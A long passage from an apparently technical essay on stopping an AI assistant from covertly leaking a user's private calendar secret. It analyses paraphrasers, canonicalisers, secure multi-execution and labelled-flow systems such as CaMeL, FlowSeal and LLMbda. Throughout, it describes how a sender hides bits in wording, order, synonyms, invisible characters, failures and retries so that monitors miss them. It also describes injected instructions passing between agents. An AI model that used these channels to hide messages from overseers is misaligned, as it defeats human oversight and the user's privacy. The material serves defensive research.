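When language models are asked to reword a text, they copy much of it. In Anwar and colleagues' tests, for five of the six channels, most word pairs in the milder paraphraser's output were already in the original. The rewrite depends on the original wording as well as the meaning, so the bound I(S; Z′) ≤ I(S; M) no longer holds. Some copying is unavoidable, since names, times and amounts must stay exact. If the assistant may propose either 10:00 or 10:05, any faithful rewording will show which it chose.

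A paraphraser can make a leak worse if it has seen the secret, but not if it works from the message alone. For example, an operator might give the paraphraser the calendar so that it can check the offer. Even if the assistant sends the same invitation every week, the paraphraser might then word it more warmly when there is an interview, which creates a leak where there was none. The paraphraser must therefore run without the calendar and without memory or notes from sessions in which it read the calendar.

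A paraphraser may also follow instructions in the text it is supposed to reword. The assistant's message could contain a request, perhaps copied from an email an attacker planted, to leave a passage unchanged. Roger and Greenblatt exclude such attacks on the paraphraser, so their figure of three bits per kilobyte doesn't show how well a paraphraser resists them.

Some paraphrasers can make hidden content easier for everyone to read. Anwar and colleagues trained one to reduce the steganographic gap on messages that used code words for coin flips, and penalised it if the receiver's answers changed. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the content usable to the sentinel as well, with almost no loss to the receiver. This helps an overseer who wants to understand a model's reasoning, but it would not keep the user's interview secret, because the colleague could still learn about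 it from the message.

### Random, fixed and repeated rewriting

An ideal paraphraser gives the same protection whether it chooses its words at random or always uses a fixed wording for each meaning, but the difference matters for an imperfect one. Suppose the assistant uses one of two synonyms for interviews and the other for everything else, and the two cases are equally likely. A deterministic rewriter that always swaps the two words removes none of this information, because a colleague who knows about the swap can reverse it. If the rewriter keeps the assistant's word 70% of the time and swaps it the other 30%, the colleague is right 70% of the time and learns about 0.12 bits.

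Random rewriting protects less against a reader who can see several rewrites of one message. For example, if eleven colleagues each receive a separately reworded copy, they can compare copies and go by the majority to identify the assistant's original word 92% of the time. The operator can avoid this by rewording the message once and sending everyone the same version. The assistant must not influence which version is sent, because a choice among eight rewrites could carry three bits.

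Rewording the text several times in succession reduces the leak further, because the observer sees only the last version. With the same 70% rewriter, a second pass cuts the leak to about 0.02 bits and a third to about 0.003. Extra passes don't remove a signal carried in the meaning, and each can introduce new errors. If every pass independently damaged 16% of messages, as the stronger paraphraser did, three passes would damage about 41%.

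### When a smaller leak is good enough

Defenders of paraphrasing can reply that it can be useful without achieving noninterference. Roger and Greenblatt wanted to stop models from hiding long chains of reasoning, which takes many bits, and they concluded that a capacity of three bits per kilobyte would make such reasoning mostly useless. Their argument also applies to long secrets. At that rate, leaking a random 128-bit key takes about 43 kilobytes of text, so an operator who limits how much an agent can write about the key can keep most of it secret.

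The reply is weaker for short secrets. At three bits per kilobyte, a 300-character invitation could carry 0.9 bits, nearly the one bit needed to reveal a yes-or-no fact such as the interview. A sender that can choose which fact to reveal, as in Schroeder de Witt's argument about strategic confinement, can do serious harm with that much.

The rate is also an average over particular encoding schemes, so it doesn't limit what any one message can carry. An operator who relies on the rate needs evidence that it still holds for senders that have adapted to the paraphraser, and must apply it to the total amount of text that concerns the same secret.

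## When output canonicalisation restores noninterference

Real paraphrasers let part of a hidden signal through because they copy some of the original wording. An operator can instead use a canonicaliser, a fixed function that maps all messages treated as equivalent to one standard form. For the scheduling assistant, the canonicaliser could extract the times from the assistant's message and list them by date in a fixed sentence. This removes every choice of wording and order, but the secret may still influence which standard form is output.

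### Equivalence classes and idempotence

The canonicaliser c converts each message z to a standard form, c(z). Two messages belong to the same equivalence class if they have the same standard form. "Could you do Thursday at 15:00 or Tuesday at 10:00?" and "She is free on Tuesday at 10:00 and Thursday at 15:00" would both become "Available: Tuesday 10:00, Thursday 15:00". A colleague who receives only the standard form can't tell which version the assistant wrote, so she learns nothing from its choice between them. A message that offers Friday belongs to another class, so she can still tell it apart from these two.

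A canonicaliser should also be idempotent, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once (c(c(z)) = c(z)). A program that swaps the two slots in every message fails this test, because a second pass restores the original order. Idempotence ensures that canonicalising doesn't disrupt the task when the receiver acts only on c(z). Suppose the colleague's calendar program is such a receiver, because it reads the times and ignores everything else. If it receives c(z) in place of z, it computes c(c(z)), which equals c(z), so it does exactly what it would have done with the original. Pandey and colleagues use this argument in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* to prove that canonicalising leaves every decision of such a receiver unchanged. Idempotence doesn't guarantee any protection against leaks, since a program that changes nothing is also idempotent.

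### Minimal requisite fidelity

The idea comes from network security. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) described an active warden that works inside a firewall and rewrites traffic as it passes. According to the paper, people had discussed such wardens for nearly two decades, but no one had published one that could stop steganography in transit.

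Fisk and colleagues asked how much detail a warden has to preserve. Their answer, minimal requisite fidelity, is the degree of fidelity that is "both acceptable to end users and destructive to covert communications". For an image, this depends on what people can see, so a warden can add noise too faint for a viewer to notice. Noise could ruin a network packet, because the receiving computer interprets its fields by strict rules, so for packets they worked out what the receiver needs from the protocol's specification. If a specification tells receivers to ignore a field, for example, a warden can set that field to zero in every packet.

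A 2001 web page from Los Alamos National Laboratory stated that a warden could completely eliminate "any" covert channel in carriers with well-defined rules. Fisk and colleagues later claimed this only for "certain" channels. The weaker claim is easier to defend because a specification identifies the details a receiver ignores, but the sender still controls the details the receiver needs.

The times in a meeting invitation have an exact meaning, so a program can standardise them safely. A greeting or an apology has no exact meaning, so the operator must decide whether the recipient needs it.

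### Proof of the condition

Let D(s) be the permitted information in private state s, and hold the public inputs fixed. After canonicalisation, the observer sees the standard form y with probability:

Q_c(y | s) = Σ over all z with c(z) = y of Q(z | s)

Probabilistic noninterference requires this probability to be the same for any two private states s and s′ with D(s) = D(s′).

Suppose the permitted information always determines the standard form. Then there is a function h such that the observer sees h(D(s)) in every run with private state s, however the assistant phrased its message. So Q_c(y | s) is 1 when y = h(D(s)) and 0 otherwise. Since D(s) = D(s′), Q_c(y | s) = Q_c(y | s′) for every y.

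Let C be the standard form the observer receives. D determines C, so I(S; C | D) = 0. The message text also satisfies the stricter two-run requirement, because any two runs with the same public inputs and permitted information produce the same text. A key that the assistant shares with a colleague makes no difference, because the message contains no choice for the key to affect.

The condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary, since an assistant that chose between two standard forms by tossing a fair coin would also leak nothing. But the canonicaliser can't check that the toss was fair, so the guarantee would again depend on trusting the assistant.

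A good canonicaliser isn't enough to meet the condition, because a program that receives only the message can't check whether the assistant chose the right class. If the assistant is supposed to offer all free slots but leaves one out whenever there is an interview, the canonicaliser will format the shorter list and pass it on.

### Why a short list of messages is not enough

A canonicaliser with K possible outputs limits each message to log₂ K bits of information, permitted or not. An assistant that can send only "Tuesday" or "Thursday" can still reveal whether there is an interview through its choice of day.

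Sorting has a similarly limited effect. Suppose eight slots are free and the assistant offers two of them. It can choose any of 28 pairs and list each pair in either order, so there are 56 possible offers, which can carry 5.8 bits. Sorting the slots by time removes the one bit carried by their order, but the choice of pair can still carry 4.8 bits.

Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, makes the same distinction for agents that exchange structured plans. If a system accepts several names for the same tool and record fields in any order, a sender can encode data in its choice of name and order. A fixed record format and a list of approved names remove these channels. But if M plans would satisfy the task and the receiver can tell them apart, the sender's choice among them can still carry log₂ M bits. In Tailor's experiments, defences worked less well on planning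 and tool-use tasks, where agents had more valid options.

Closing that channel requires a rule that selects one valid option. Tailor proposes a fixed tie-break based on public random numbers, which prevents an agent from redrawing until the result suits it. For the scheduling assistant, a simple rule would be "offer the two earliest free slots". The program that enforces this rule needs the free/busy list, because the message doesn't show which slots were available. With the list and the rule, the program could also compute the offer without the assistant.

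### Leakage through task errors

Some agents can't follow such a rule perfectly, because the task itself takes judgment. Pandey and colleagues bound the leak in this case by how often the agent gets the task wrong. In their routing task, the permitted information is the correct route R, and N is the rest of the private state. Each route has one correct standard form. If the canonicaliser has K possible outputs and produces the wrong one with probability ε, then for any sender:

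I(N; C | R) ≤ h₂(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

Here h₂(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. The formula counts the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who already knows the correct route. Not knowing whether the message is right contributes at most h₂(ε) bits. In the fraction ε of cases where it is wrong, it could be any of the other K − 1 messages. If the agent never makes an error, both terms are zero and the earlier proof applies.

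The bound is tighter for a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the route. Any method of guessing the bit from the message then has an accuracy within ε of one half, and the message carries at most 2ε bits of information about it. A reader given the correct standard form instead of the message actually sent would be right half the time, because the correct form depends only on the route. The actual message differs from that form in a fraction ε of cases, so it can change her accuracy by at most ε.

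The factor of two can't be lowered for all error rates. A sender that misroutes exactly the reports whose private bit is 1 has an error rate of one half and reveals the whole bit to anyone who knows the correct routes. At small error rates, the largest possible leak is closer to ε than to 2ε.

The tighter bound doesn't apply to rare secrets. Suppose one report in a hundred contains a particular diagnosis, and the sender misroutes exactly those reports. Its error rate is 1%, yet anyone who knows the correct routes can always tell whether a report contains the diagnosis. This is consistent with the general bound, because such a rare fact has little entropy. An operator protecting a rare, damaging secret therefore can't rely on a low error rate alone.

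### A test with seventeen messages

Pandey and colleagues also tried a canonicaliser in their routing experiment with 16 teams. The receiver was a simple program that looked for exactly one valid line for the fault and one for the severity, and ignored the model's short summary. The canonicaliser read each message with the same program, then sent one fixed text for the route it found, or REJECT if it found none, so it could send only 17 different messages.

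Before canonicalisation, the sender that chose among drafts revealed the private bit in every test round. After canonicalisation, the same decoding method recovered it in 49.95% of rounds, about what guessing would give. The error bound applies to every decoding method, including any that might have done better than this one.

The sender misrouted 115 of the 8,192 reports, or 1.40%, so no method could have recovered the bit in more than 51.40% of the test rounds. Information about the bit is at most 2 × 1.40%, or about 0.028 bits per message. Allowing for sampling error in the misrouting rate raises this bound to 0.033 bits at 95% confidence. The general bound for everything else in the private state taken together is about 0.163 bits.

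The receiver made the same decision before and after canonicalisation in all 57,344 comparisons, for both honest and leaking senders, so routing accuracy did not change. The theory guaranteed this result because the canonicaliser and the receiver read messages in the same way, so the comparisons only confirm that the software worked.

These bounds apply to single messages, and leaks about a lasting secret can add up. Suppose a sender holds the same private bit across 100 reports, and misroutes each report independently with probability 2.8% if the bit is 1 and never if it is 0. If both values are equally likely, the average error rate is again 1.4%. When the bit is 1, there is a 94% chance of at least one error in the 100 reports, and an observer who later learns the correct routes can infer the bit from that error.

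### Receivers with a key and receivers who need free text

The bounds also hold when the sender and receiver share a key, provided the key is independent of the private state. For each fixed key, the sender behaves like an ordinary sender with some error rate, so the bounds apply. Averaging these error rates over all keys gives the overall error rate ε, so the same bounds hold for the keyed sender.

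The operator needs only the correct routes for a sample of reports to estimate how often the sender misroutes them. She doesn't need the private bit or the key. This is a considerable advantage over statistical monitoring, which can fail against a keyed sender even when the auditor knows the secret behind every message. The operator does have to keep measuring, because a sender that starts to misroute more reports can leak more.

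Pandey and colleagues exclude receivers who need free text. The bounds assume that the receiver acts only on the standard form, and the 17 messages left out the summary. If a repair team needs that summary, the canonicaliser has to pass it on in some form. Millions of sentences might summarise a report acceptably, so there is no single correct output to count errors against. Anderson had already pointed out that some kinds of cover text limit what even an active censor can do.

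The operator could have the model choose from, say, 20 standard descriptions instead of writing a summary, which would cap the additional leak at 4.3 bits per message. The cap would fall to almost nothing only if each report had one correct description and the model nearly always chose it. Where two descriptions fit equally well, the model's choice between them could carry the private bit without causing an error the operator could count.

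### Metere's text benchmark

Messages to people usually contain free text, so Metere standardises the text's features one at a time. In May 2026 he tested the monitor, a product of his company, Enclawed, LLC. He used the programs described earlier, which hid random bits in ordinary messages, and their matching decoders.

He ran 20 trials for each combination of hiding program and setting. In the default setting, the monitor applied only the steps he classes as lossless and a filter for passwords and similar data. The stricter setting also applied steps that can change what a reader sees or block a message. The table shows how much each setting reduced the information recovered.

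| What carried the hidden bits | Default setting | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, including variation selectors | 100% | 100% |
| Characters that control reading direction | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 100% | 100% |
| Order of fields in a record | 100% | 100% |
| Number of spaces | 0% | 100% |
| Repeated punctuation | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% | 100% |
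| Blocks of encoded data | 0% | 100% |

In the default setting, the monitor still flagged the hidden content in every trial, including the four kinds it let through. The benchmark doesn't report how often the monitor flags harmless messages.

The benchmark result for spaces conflicts with an illustration in Metere's paper. The illustration shows the lossless canonicaliser removing extra spaces, but in the benchmark the hidden bits survived until the monitor applied the lossy steps. The software may have changed between the two, or the benchmark may have used spacing that the lossless step does not remove.

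The small number of trials matters less than it would for a statistical monitor, because a fixed program that turns a certain look-alike letter into its ordinary form will do so every time. A larger uncertainty is whether the tests included the variations a determined sender would use.

### Known and unknown variations

Metere's list of carriers closely matches his list of monitor steps, and it covers only variations that the monitor already had a step for. One step handles invisible characters, look-alike letters and field order, another handles spaces and punctuation, and a third handles synonyms, contractions and the choice between active and passive sentences. A scanner looks for blocks of encoded data.

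Metere tested word choice, contractions and active or passive sentences separately, with 40 trials each, and the receivers recovered nothing once the monitor had standardised the text. The hiding program must have used only synonyms on the monitor's list, because any others would have come through unchanged and the receivers could have read them. All four receivers scored exactly 51.6%, probably because each gave the same answer every time and was right whenever the random bit matched it.

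Metere acknowledges that no finite set of rules can cover every variation in phrasing, clause order or tone. To handle these variations, he offers a language model that rewords the whole message, but he left it out of the benchmark because its output isn't reproducible. This rewording is paraphrasing, so it has the same weaknesses as other paraphrasing.

A sender that knows the defence can also look for what it misses. In Metere's image tests, one setting reduced the receiver to guessing when the sender used the smallest differences in colour, but the receiver recovered everything when the sender switched to slightly larger ones. Metere therefore chose a stricter default, but he reports no comparable test of a text sender that adapts to the monitor. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes network covert channels that adjust automatically to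 get past new filters.

Pandey and colleagues' canonicaliser builds each message from the route and discards everything else, including variations that nobody has listed. Metere's monitor starts from the original text and removes only the variations on its list, so any others remain. His benchmark is therefore evidence that the monitor closes the listed channels, but it doesn't establish noninterference for the whole text.

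### Costs

Even steps that Metere calls lossless can damage text in some languages. Removing invisible characters can make Persian words illegible, and Arabic or Hebrew text mixed with English sometimes needs characters that control reading direction. Replacing every Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one with its Latin counterpart would corrupt Russian names.

The lossy steps affect ordinary messages more often. Metere warns that strict settings can rewrite or block long pieces of code, carefully formatted tables and attached data files. A step that standardises spacing could break working code in languages such as Python, where spaces at the start of a line can change what a program does. He therefore recommends first running these steps without letting them change anything. During that time, the channels through spaces, punctuation and synonyms stay open.

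Standard wording also loses nuance. "She would prefer Tuesday but could manage Thursday" and "She is free on Tuesday and Thursday" contain the same slots, but only the first includes her preference, which helps a colleague choose. The operator could add a field for the preferred slot to keep this information. With two slots, that field can carry up to one bit, enough to reveal the interview, unless permitted information determines the preference as well.

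Some defences add delay. Xing, Kang and Chen write in *NetWarden* that existing defences against covert channels in network traffic all reduce performance, and their system tries to compensate by temporarily speeding up connections. The strictest mode of Tailor's system attaches a cryptographic proof to every message and takes a median of 27.5 seconds for each. When the system proves only a sample of messages, the others take about a third of a millisecond each. The proofs evidently cause most of the delay, so an operator who runs the canonicaliser herself and doesn't need to prove to anyone else that it ran can avoid that delay.

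Finally, the operator has to decide what happens when the canonicaliser can't read a message. If the canonicaliser sends "No times available", the assistant can signal an interview week by writing nonsense. Blocking the message lets the assistant signal the same fact through silence, and asking it to try again may cause a delay that the colleague notices. Pandey and colleagues count a rejection as a routing error, so their bound includes this signal.

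A canonicaliser with access to the free/busy list could do better if the rule is to offer every free slot. It could replace any wrong or unreadable draft from the assistant with the correct list in the usual format. The colleague would then receive the same text whether or not the assistant had made an error, although she might still notice a difference in timing.

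## Keeping the secret from the part that writes the output

A program that holds the free/busy list can write a correct offer in a fixed sentence without the assistant. The user may still prefer a language model to write her invitations, because colleagues like natural messages. She can have this without leaks if the model that writes to colleagues never receives the reason for the Wednesday block.

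### One run for each level of secrecy

Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens proposed a general method of this kind, secure multi-execution, in 2010. The system runs the program once for each level of secrecy. Each run receives only the inputs that its level permits, with a fixed placeholder for everything else. People at a given level receive outputs only from the run for that level.

The scheduling assistant needs two levels. The public run receives the colleague's request and a calendar in which every busy block is labeled only "busy", while the private run receives the full calendar. Each run may write an invitation for the colleague and a reminder for the user. The system sends the public run's invitation and the private run's reminder, and discards the rest. The user gets a reminder to prepare for her interview, and the colleague gets an invitation from a run whose calendar showed only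 when she was free.

Suppose the program puts Tuesday first when there is an interview and Thursday first otherwise. The public run never finds an interview, so it puts Thursday first every week. The private run still follows the leaking rule, but nobody receives its invitation.

The proof is short. Hold the public inputs fixed, and let R(z | d) be the probability that the public run writes message z when the permitted information is d. The colleague then sees z with probability:

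Q(z | s) = R(z | D(s))

If two private states s and s′ have the same permitted information, meaning D(s) = D(s′), then Q(z | s) = Q(z | s′) for every message z. This is probabilistic noninterference. The proof holds for any R, so nobody has to inspect the program. It may be malicious, follow instructions an attacker planted in the request, or share a key with the colleague, as long as the key is independent of the secret.

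Secure multi-execution also leaves the output of harmless programs unchanged. If the reason never affected the invitation, replacing the reason with a placeholder doesn't affect it either. Pandey and colleagues therefore describe the method as enforcing noninterference precisely, which no monitor of single runs can do. The method avoids the monitors' dilemma because it changes the program's input, so no one has to decide whether a message is suspicious.

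If the user doesn't need private reminders, the operator can drop the private run and give the model only a free/busy list, which a small ordinary program makes from the calendar. The operator still has to trust that program. If it copies the colour of each calendar entry, and the user marks interviews in red, the list reveals which busy times are interviews.

### What the runs share

The proof assumes that the public run receives nothing else that depends on the secret. Agents often keep notes between sessions, which can break this assumption. If the private run saves "keep Wednesday clear for the interview" and the public run reads the note a day later, the public run's output can again depend on the secret. In a shared-resource matrix with one column for each run, no attribute may have an M (modify) for the private run and an R (reference) for the public one. Information may safely flow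 from the public run to the private one.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that stores its results with security labels and lets the model that plans later tasks read only a description of each result. This hides the contents, but the description also needs a label. The description "train times for the interview" would reveal the reason for the trip to a planner that never read the result itself.

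Instructions between agents cause a similar problem. In many systems, one agent reads everything and gives parts of the task to others. If the agent that has read the full calendar asks a second agent to write the invitation, it can let the reason affect how it phrases the request, and the invitation may reflect that phrasing. The public run should therefore get its request directly from the colleague or from the user's standing instructions. Something outside the private run must also start the public run, or the private run could signal by leaving a request unanswered.

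Separating the runs removes one timing leak, since the public run never reads the long job description that used to delay its reply. But the runs may still compete for the same processor or request limit. Sending the invitation before the private run starts protects that invitation, though a later one may have to wait for the private run to finish. Separate resources or fixed release times can close this channel, with the drawbacks described earlier.

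Running a program twice can also repeat its side effects, such as booking two meeting rooms. To prevent this, the system must assign each action to one run and give the private run a copy of any public result it needs. Some actions don't fit either level. If the assistant uses a company card to buy a train ticket to the interview, the reason is private but the card statement is not. If the private run makes that purchase, the secret affects what the person checking the statement sees.

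Two complete runs of the model take roughly twice the compute of one, and more levels require more runs. If the user has three kinds of secret and can share each separately, a colleague could have any of 2³ = 8 sets of permissions. The system needs a run for each set actually in use.

### Answers that must depend on the secret

Suppose a colleague asks whether the Wednesday block can move. The public run can't answer, because it has access only to the fact that the user is busy. The operator can add a release step, a small program outside both runs that reads the private calendar and passes one approved fact to the public run. That fact could be whether the user has marked the block as movable. The release is a form of declassification, so the mark becomes permitted information and the guarantee covers everything else.

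The private run must not control the release. If it could set the mark, it could reveal which events are interviews by marking them "movable" and everything else "fixed". Even if it only decided when the release step ran, it could signal by running it or not. The user should set the mark herself, and a fixed rule should decide when the system passes it on. If she marks only interviews as fixed, colleagues may work out what the mark means, and no program can correct that.

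The colleague shouldn't control the release either. Someone who can ask any yes-or-no question about the private calendar can distinguish about a million possible reasons with twenty questions, even though each answer is only one bit. So the operator has to decide in advance which questions the release step may answer, and keep a running total of the answers about each secret.

### Labels that follow the data

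Private and permitted information are sometimes hard to separate before an agent starts work. In those cases, a system can use information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as the agent works. A summary of a public email and a private calendar entry gets the stricter of the two labels. Before the agent sends the summary, the system checks whether the recipient may receive data with that label.

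Labels catch copies well, including reworded ones if the system gives the new text the label of its source, but they less reliably catch implicit flows, in which a secret affects a choice without becoming part of the data. If the assistant puts Tuesday first because of the interview, both slots can still carry a label that allows them to be sent to the colleague. Pandey and colleagues note that a system that also labels the effects of choices has to reject nearly every message the agent sends after reading the secret.

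Fides, a system for AI agents from Costa and colleagues, labels everything read by its planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. It can also put a value in a variable that the planner can pass to a tool without reading. If Fides hides the reasons listed in the calendar this way, the planner behaves much as it would in the public run.

CaMeL uses two models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains. One reads the user's request and writes a program for the task. The other reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks tool calls against security policies.

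*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which labels private records by owner and uses code that the agent can't influence to intercept every tool call. It allows messages to recipients the owner trusts and blocks messages to blacklisted recipients. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the message with the private records and outputs only SAFE or BLOCKED.

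| | Fides | CaMeL | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries a label | Everything the planner has read, and each input to a tool | Each value in the program, with its origin and permitted readers | Private records and anything derived from them |
| What the system blocks | Tool calls whose labels break the policy | Tool calls that break the policy for that tool | Messages to blacklisted recipients, and messages to unknown ones that the checking model rejects |
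| What its designers prove | No direct flow of secret data, and protection of trusted data, for one design of agent | No comparable theorem | No private content reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake |
| What the main tests measure | Attacks by injected instructions, and completed tasks | Attacks by injected instructions, and completed tasks | Private items leaked, and completed tasks |
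| Implicit flows that remain | Which tool the agent calls, and whether it calls one | Values left unchanged because the program skipped a step | Omissions, choices of order and content split between channels, if the checking model misses them |

Descriptions of how Fides enforces policy conflict. Shim and colleagues write that it leaves all enforcement to the language model. But Girrens and Wang describe checks on every tool call, and Microsoft (2026), which has added Fides to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, describes the enforcement as deterministic. This agrees with Costa and colleagues' own account, so the better-supported weakness of Fides is its handling of choices. Fides also has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes-or-no answers, on the ground that they carry little information. Costa and colleagues didn't use the exception in their tests,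 and it would be poorly suited to a yes-or-no secret such as the interview.

FlowSeal has the most direct evidence on leakage. In one test, an attacker asked the agent to clean up a list of true and false records about someone. The agent deleted the false ones, so the attacker learned the truth from the records that remained, even though the agent had written nothing private. This attack revealed 75.6% of the private items under a defence that relied on instructions to the agent, and 2.3% under FlowSeal. An attack that asked the agent to fill in a shared document revealed 52.2% under the instruction-based defence and 0.5% under FlowSeal.

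These results depend heavily on the checking model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always blocked unknown recipients, the agent completed no ordinary tasks. With a rule that approved every message, leakage in the shared-document attack rose to 24.9%. The checking model also sees only one proposed message at a time, so, like any single-run monitor, it can't reliably catch an assistant that puts Tuesday first for interviews. Shim and colleagues didn't test leaks of this kind.

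FlowSeal's release step also left many legitimate requests unanswered in testing, because the agent asked the owner of a record for permission to share it less often than agents under four other defences did. The owner always agreed when asked, but FlowSeal's agent shared the record in 33% of runs, compared with 61% to 87% for the other defences.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data, but the second included it in its request to the third. The third agent trusted the whole request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A new version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. It stopped every attack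 in a test with five models. The test shows that outsiders couldn't redirect the agents, but it used no secrecy policies, so it doesn't show that the agents kept secrets.

Girrens and Wang's system comes closer to covering implicit flows. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and the system tracks labels through the plan's data and branches. Turning on the label checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Most of the loss came from checks that stop untrusted data from affecting trusted actions, so a system that protected only secrets might complete more tasks.

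Li and colleagues use noninterference only as a standard for comparison with PACE, and their proofs cover only the paths represented in its records. The version they tested could also restore calls that one of its checks had blocked, which can undo the separation that the proofs require.

### What LLMbda guarantees

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a stronger result for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value in LLMbda and every conversation with a model carries a label. The result holds for any program in the language, even one that requests new code from a model and runs it. The proof checker Lean has verified the proofs, which describe the same interpreter that runs the agents.

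The guarantee is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It means that a secret may affect whether a program finishes, but must not otherwise affect the probabilities of what the observer sees.

The exact requirement compares two lists, one for each of two secrets, that give the probability of each visible result. If the program sometimes fails to finish, the probabilities in a list add up to less than one. A third list must exist whose entries are at least as large as the corresponding entries in both of the first two and add up to at most one. If the program always finishes, the first two lists must therefore be identical, which is ordinary probabilistic noninterference. The 90/10 assistant fails because the third list would need at least 0.9 for each order, or 1.8 in total.

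The exception for unfinished runs can expose a short secret. The assistant that stays silent only in interview weeks satisfies the requirement, just as it satisfied one version of observational determinism. So does an assistant that tosses a coin to choose the order, then answers only if the coin chose Tuesday in an interview week or Thursday in another week, and otherwise stops. It answers half the time in either kind of week, but every answer reveals which kind it is. It still satisfies the requirement because the third list needs only 0.5 for each order, which adds up to exactly one.

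Garby and colleagues prove that the two lists of visible results differ by at most the average chance that the program fails to finish. They measure the difference as half the sum of the gaps between matching entries. In the coin example, the difference and the average chance of failure are both one half. If an agent failed in 1% of runs with either secret, the difference could be at most one percentage point. An operator who relies on this guarantee needs to show that failures are rare, since equal failure rates don't rule out a leak.

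LLMbda also lets a program relabel untrusted data as trusted, for example when a model has sorted an email into one of a few fixed categories. Garby and colleagues prove that such relabelling can't release secrets. Their theorem also holds with trust and secrecy swapped, but a program that could relabel secrets as public would keep only the guarantee about trust.

The guarantee doesn't cover how long a program takes, because LLMbda has no clock. LLMbda also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, so the proof doesn't cover a real tool that reveals information in some other way.

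An LLMbda agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL completed 67% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. The comparison favours LLMbda somewhat, because its agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies and could relabel untrusted data. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Both successful attacks replaced a file whose payment instructions the user had asked the agent to follow. The attacks tested whether outsiders could misuse the agent, and none tested leaks through order or wording.

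### The dispute over CaMeL's retries

A termination channel carries at most one bit per run, but Garby and colleagues argue that CaMeL lets these bits add up. CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels within each program, but when a program fails, an ordinary loop outside the interpreter has the model try again. A secret can determine whether a security policy blocks the first program, and the next attempt can depend on whether it was blocked. If the loop repeats often enough, it can reveal a secret of any length. A four-digit code would take 14 failures, at one bit each. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, but Garby and colleagues point out that this provides no formal guarantee.

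The LLMbda agent avoids such a loop by revising its program on invented data until the program works, and only then running it on the real data. In Girrens and Wang's system, the planner produces one plan per request and gets no feedback on whether the plan passed.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can miss an information flow when a program skips a step. Suppose a note labelled public contains the word "interview", and the program changes it to "meeting" only if a secret calendar entry is an ordinary meeting. If the entry is an interview, the program doesn't change the note, so the label stays public even though the note now reveals the interview. LLMbda stops a program before it changes public data in a branch that depends on a secret. This prevents the leak through the note, though the stop itself can reveal one bit.

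Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, replied in October 2026. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, so the criticism of the loop doesn't apply. They accept that it inherits the problem with skipped steps because it uses CaMeL's interpreter. They acknowledge that untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan the agent follows, which the LLMbda guarantee would forbid.

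Their reply addresses repeated leaks but not a single leak. If a plan fails only in interview weeks, its first failure reveals the interview. Plans can also contain retries. In one example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, the plan calls an agent again if the first call returns an error. The interpreter tracks this second call, unlike retries in CaMeL's outer loop, but still misses skipped steps.

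### Fixed and verified sampling

A sender can also leak through a language model's random choices. Fixed sampling removes these choices by making the output depend only on the input. For example, the model can take the most likely next word every time, or use random numbers published in advance. With verified sampling, a second party reruns the model on the same input and checks that the message matches. If properly enforced, either method would have stopped the sender that chose among drafts in the routing experiment.

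Neither method protects a secret that is part of the input. Let f(s) be the message that a deterministic assistant writes in private state s. Noninterference requires f(s) = f(s′) whenever D(s) = D(s′), and fixed sampling does nothing to ensure this. An assistant that puts Tuesday first exactly when there is an interview makes no random choices, yet it reveals every interview. It also passes every check by the second party, who gives the model the same calendar and gets the same message, so finding the leak would take a paired test.

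Fixed sampling can even make an accidental leak easier to read. With fresh private random numbers, the assistant might use each of two greetings equally often whatever the reason, so a colleague learns nothing from the greeting. With published random numbers, it might always use one greeting for an interview and the other for an ordinary meeting. A colleague who has the same model and knows the rest of the input could then compute the message for each possible reason and see which one matches the message she received.

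The method is more useful for the public run because that run's input contains no reason, so a second party can check the message without learning the secret. A match shows that nobody who knew about the interview picked the message from several drafts. The random numbers must come from a source that nobody who knows the secret can influence, or that person could choose numbers that produce the message they want. The match must also be exact, because a checker who accepts near matches lets the sender choose among them. Even an honest message can fail this test, since different computers can round the same calculation differently and occasionally produce a different word.
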